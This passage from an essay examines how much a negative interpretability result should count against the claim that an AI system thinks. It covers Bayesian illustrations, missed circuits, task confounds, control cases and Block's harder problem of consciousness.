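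Birch's problem is especially severe for consciousness because researchers rely on people's reports of their experience, and many people with brain damage can't give them. Someone who can't describe a thought may still be able to solve a puzzle, so researchers studying thinking have more ways to find out which parts of M a person can think without.

To show that something is necessary for every thinker, researchers would need an argument based on what the task of thinking requires. For example, no physical system can store the answers to an unlimited range of problems, so a system that could solve them all would need a procedure that works on new cases. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) uses a similar argument to defend a measure of intelligence that falls towards zero for a system that relies purely on memory. This argument is a good reason to require some general procedure,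 but not to require the one humans use.

Criteria based on what a mental process does can therefore rule out a system in a way that a list of human parts can't. Branding describes researchers who think the function of consciousness is something like flexible decision-making and doubt that an animal without this ability is conscious. He objects that a process can have different functions in different species, just as keratin forms scales in reptiles and fur in mammals. This objection has less force for thinking in the working sense, because the definition specifies what thinking does. If a system has no internal states that stand for anything, it isn't thinking in that sense.

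### How far a negative result should change our minds

A negative result can be evidence that an AI system isn't thinking, even if it doesn't prove it. The strength of that evidence depends on how often systems that do think would test negative. Suppose there are 200 AI systems, of which 100 think and 100 don't, so that each has a 50% chance of being a thinker before the test. Suppose also that 98 of the 100 non-thinkers test negative.

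| Illustrative figures | If many machines think in other ways | If nearly all thinkers have M |
|---|---|---|
| Thinkers that test negative | 60 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Chance that a system thinks after a negative result | 60 / (60 + 98) = 38% | 5 / (5 + 98) = 5% |
| Chance that a system thinks after a positive result | 40 / (40 + 2) = 95% | 95 / (95 + 2) = 98% |

The two columns hardly differ on a positive result, so people who disagree about other ways of thinking can still agree on what it would show. But they would correctly draw different conclusions from the same negative result. Someone who expects machines to think in many ways should lower their probability that the system thinks only from 50% to 38%, while someone who expects nearly every thinker to have M should become almost certain that it doesn't.

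Better tools would do little to resolve this, because the disagreement about other ways of thinking matters far more than the tools' errors. Suppose that, of the 60 thinkers that test negative, 50 think in another way and 10 have M but the tools missed it. Perfect tools would detect M in those 10, and the probability that a system that tests negative is thinking would fall from 38% to 50 / (50 + 98), or 34%.

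How sure someone should be after a negative result also depends on how sure they were before it. Someone who was 90% sure that a system thinks, perhaps because of its work in mathematics, would be 85% sure after a negative result under the assumptions in the first column, and 31% sure under those in the second.

Medical researchers can estimate how often a test misses a condition by trying it on people known to have it. Researchers can do part of this for M by testing people. But to estimate how many thinking machines would test negative, they would need a set of machines that everyone agrees can think, and the test would be unnecessary if people could already agree on which machines think.

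### When the tools miss something

A test can miss a capacity even in people. In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024) asked patients with severe brain injuries to do things such as imagine playing tennis, and looked for a response in brain scans or electrical recordings. Of 241 patients who didn't visibly respond to commands, 60 showed a response in the brain. But the test found no brain response in 69 (62%) of the 112 patients who had visibly followed commands at the bedside.

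Every patient was human, so none of those misses can be due to a non-human mechanism. Bodien and colleagues suggest that the tasks may have demanded more memory and sustained attention than a simple request at the bedside. The analysis was also strict, to avoid false positives. Even healthy volunteers did not always produce a response in the centres' earlier studies, where the rate ranged from 70% to 100%.

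Failing to find a circuit in a neural network doesn't show that none exists. A search usually covers only some of the network's parts, and when researchers disable one part, another may take over its job and hide the effect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also warns that as models grow, they may reason in ways that researchers can't yet trace.

Researchers may also find the right circuit and then reject it. To score a candidate circuit, they usually replace the signals from the rest of the network, often with signals recorded on a different text, and check whether the circuit still produces the network's answers. But the circuit normally receives some of those signals as input, so replacing them changes the conditions it works in. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits that four automated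 methods had found in language models. In 13–24% of pairs, depending on the method, the usual score favoured the circuit that was worse at reproducing the model's answers. The paper also found that, in networks whose mechanism was known in advance, a worse circuit sometimes scored higher than the true one.

The circuits researchers accept may also be incomplete. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) found that circuits identified by hand, and those from most of the automated methods it tested, mostly reproduce a model's correct answers and don't adequately account for its mistakes. This is especially a problem when comparing models with people, because mistakes are some of the best evidence of which procedure someone is following. If the circuit leaves out the source of a model's errors, the model could seem less humanlike than it is.

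### When the task gets in the way

Even perfect tools would not help if the task stopped the model from using an ability it has. Millière and Rathkopf call the causes of such failures auxiliary factors, and distinguish three kinds in language models. The task may also demand an ability unrelated to the one being tested. The model may not get enough computation, as when a reasoning model fails with a short chain of thought and succeeds with a longer one. Or another process may interfere, as memorised answers did in the network that had already learned to add by rotation. People have similar problems. A bilingual child may do badly on a vocabulary test because the word in the other language keeps coming to mind.

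Their example of an extra demand uses analogies between strings of letters. If ABC changes to ABE, then MNO should change to MNQ, because the last letter moves two places along the alphabet. Language models did well on puzzles like this in 2023. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then tested models on such puzzles with the alphabet in a different order, and the models did much worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to draw analogies.

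To see why that doesn't follow, suppose the new alphabet begins H, T, B, R, K, W, D, M, S, F. If HTB changes to HTK, what should WDM change to? Solving this takes two steps:

1. *Find the rule.* B is third in the list and K is fifth, so the last letter moves two places along.
2. *Apply it.* M is eighth, so the new letter is tenth, which is F. The answer is WDF.

To solve the analogy, one has to see that whatever happened to HTB should happen to WDM. But working out the change and applying it both require finding a letter's place in an unfamiliar list and counting along it, and the models of the time counted badly. Webb and colleagues, who had run the original tests, argued that this explained the drop in performance. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can look back at the list and point.

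If the models were bad at analogies, they should still fail when they can use a program to do the counting. If they were only bad at counting, they should improve with the program and fail at plain counting questions that involve no analogy. A researcher who looked for the human mechanism for analogy only while the models were failing at the new puzzles might have found nothing and wrongly concluded that the models lacked it.

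### When the mechanism is there but idle

A model may also have a procedure that it seldom uses. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared nine reasoning models with the ordinary language models they were built from. For each pair, they looked for patterns of internal activity that would make the ordinary model do something typical of reasoning, such as checking a result or setting a smaller goal. As the ordinary model wrote, they used the reasoning model's internal activity to decide when to add each pattern.

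In pairs where the reasoning model had learned by trial and error, the patterns closed about 76% of the gap between the two models' mathematics scores, even though the researchers intervened on only 5–12% of tokens. They closed only 11% of the gap when the reasoning model had learned by imitating a stronger model's worked solutions. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that trial and error mostly teaches a model when to use procedures it already has, while imitation gives it new ones. The ordinary models had a good deal of help, since the patterns were fitted to the reasoning model's text and timed by its activity. But someone who tested them without this help could easily have concluded that the procedures weren't there.

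It isn't always clear what counts as having a mechanism. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) examined backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and returns to an earlier point. The reasoning model backtracked when researchers added a pattern taken from the ordinary model, but the ordinary model did not backtrack when they added the same pattern to it. The ordinary model seems to have had part of the mechanism without the connections needed to make it work. It would therefore pass a test of whether a certain state exists but fail a test of what that state does.

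### Controls for the test

Anyone who plans to use such a test on a disputed machine should first try it on cases where there is good reason to expect a particular result, ideally starting with people who reason in unusual ways. Many people trained on an abacus can add in their heads by picturing the beads. People with aphantasia, who report having no mental images, can still work out whether two drawings show the same block figure from different angles. If these people test negative for M, the criterion is too fine-grained, because they are plainly thinking.

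Animals are a less certain control, since people disagree about which of them think, but unlike a language model, a crow can't have picked up signs of thinking from human writing. Simpler animals would test the criterion further. Hermit crabs live in shells they find, and Branding describes experiments in which they choose heavier shells in stronger currents. They will leave a better shell for a worse one if only the worse one fits through a narrow gap in an escape maze. If a crab failed the test, researchers would have to decide whether it lacks thought or only the human kind, and it would be useful to have that argument before a commercial product depends on the outcome.

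Researchers also need to test systems that should fail. They could build a lookup table that gives the right answer to every question in the test, run it through the same analysis, and check that it fails. A network with random weights would be another good control, because it has the same design as a language model but hasn't learned anything.

Controls like these can reveal faults in a test. Brain recordings like those Bodien and colleagues used are supposed to show whether a patient is following a command. Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026), in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, applied ten published methods of analysis to recordings from patients who had received no command. Three methods found a response in 14–23% of patients, and the other seven found one in 0–7%. With one of the three, repeating the test raised the share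 of patients with at least one false response from 14% after one run to 63% after seven.

A team that searches a language model layer by layer until something looks like M runs the same risk. In the invented example above, 40 thinkers and only 2 of the 100 non-thinkers tested positive, so a positive result raised the probability of thinking from 50% to 95%. If 23 of the non-thinkers had tested positive, it would have raised the probability only to 63%. Showing that the false positive rate is as low as 2% would also take a lot of work. If none of 150 known non-thinkers tested positive, researchers could be about 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 2%, but only for systems similar to those they tested. It would be hard to find 150 systems that resemble a modern language model and that everyone agrees don't think.

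The test conditions also have to match for people and models. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people did better than language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with nested clauses. The people, but not the models, had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

### What the result would leave open

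A negative result would not change what the system can do. The proof of the local smoothing conjecture would still be correct if researchers discovered that the model had produced it by a process no human mathematician uses. Likewise, a model that can break into a computer network can do so whether or not we call its internal process thinking, so anyone deciding what access to give it should base the decision on what it does.

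The result would not show whether the system is conscious either, because thinking in the working sense doesn't require experience. Failing to find M would be evidence about experience only if M included something that a theory of consciousness requires, such as a global workspace, and we accepted that theory.

How we should treat the system is a separate question that depends partly on ethics. Many people think the capacity to suffer matters most, and a test for thinking doesn't measure that. The consequences of a mistake matter too. Bodien and colleagues point out that failing to detect a patient's hidden awareness could affect a decision to withdraw life support. The test for hidden awareness misses most patients who can visibly follow commands, so a doctor would be wrong to treat a negative result as proof that the patient is unaware.

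### Block's harder problem

Block (2002) argues in *The Harder Problem of Consciousness* that even if we knew exactly what consciousness is in the human brain, we might have no grounds for deciding whether a differently built being has it. If so, imperfect tests are not the only obstacle to identifying consciousness in such a being.

His example is Commander Data, an android from the television series *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. Block supposes that Data's inner states have all the causes and effects that common sense associates with a mind, so damage makes him say "ouch" and try to avoid more of it. But the machinery behind those states is fundamentally different from a brain. Data's resemblance to us is a reason to think he is conscious, but Block thinks that learning how Data is built greatly weakens that reason. He also thinks the difference in construction is not a good enough reason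 to conclude that Data isn't conscious. Block concludes that we have no idea what evidence would justify a belief either way, though he allows that we might some day.

One objection is that similar effects usually have similar causes, so since experience helps to produce our behaviour, it presumably helps to produce Data's. Block answers with two computers that do the same calculations, one using electricity and the other using fluid in pipes. The fluid makes the second computer work, but we can't infer that the first contains fluid.

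The philosopher Brian McLaughlin objects that behaviour is evidence of a mind only because it suggests that a creature is built like us. We believe that babies are conscious, even though they behave very differently from adults, because they have brains like ours. A robot that behaved exactly like a baby would give us little reason to think it was conscious. So, he argues, we should conclude that Data isn't conscious once we learn how Data is built. Block replies that this would follow only if consciousness had to have the same physical basis everywhere, and McLaughlin's argument doesn't show that it does.

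Block's problem would make a negative result useless for deciding whether Data has experiences, but he does not think it applies to thought in the same way. Discussing a view of the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's, he says we could be content with one science of human thought and another of machine thought, even if no single science covered both. "Jade" is the name of two different minerals, nephrite and jadeite, and once a geologist has described both, there is no hidden fact about which is really jade. "Thinking" could also be a name for two different things. But Block believes any two beings that have experiences share a real similarity, so describing how each of them works would leave something unexplained.

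That seems right for thinking in the working sense. Researchers could in principle find out which of a machine's internal states stand for things, how the machine combines them and how they lead to its conclusions. If researchers knew all that and still weren't sure whether to call the process thinking, the remaining question would mostly be about how to use the word. But if a thought has to be felt, as some believe, Block's problem still applies in full, because researchers could know everything about the machine's procedure and still not know whether it thinks.

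It also carries over in part if "thinking" works like "gold" and names a natural kind. Branding quotes Tim Bayne and colleagues, who compare building a theory of consciousness from people alone to building a theory of the elements from copper alone. Chemists could say what makes something gold because they had studied many other substances. Researchers would likewise have to study things that aren't human, including the machines the test was supposed to judge, to find out whether human thinking is the only kind.
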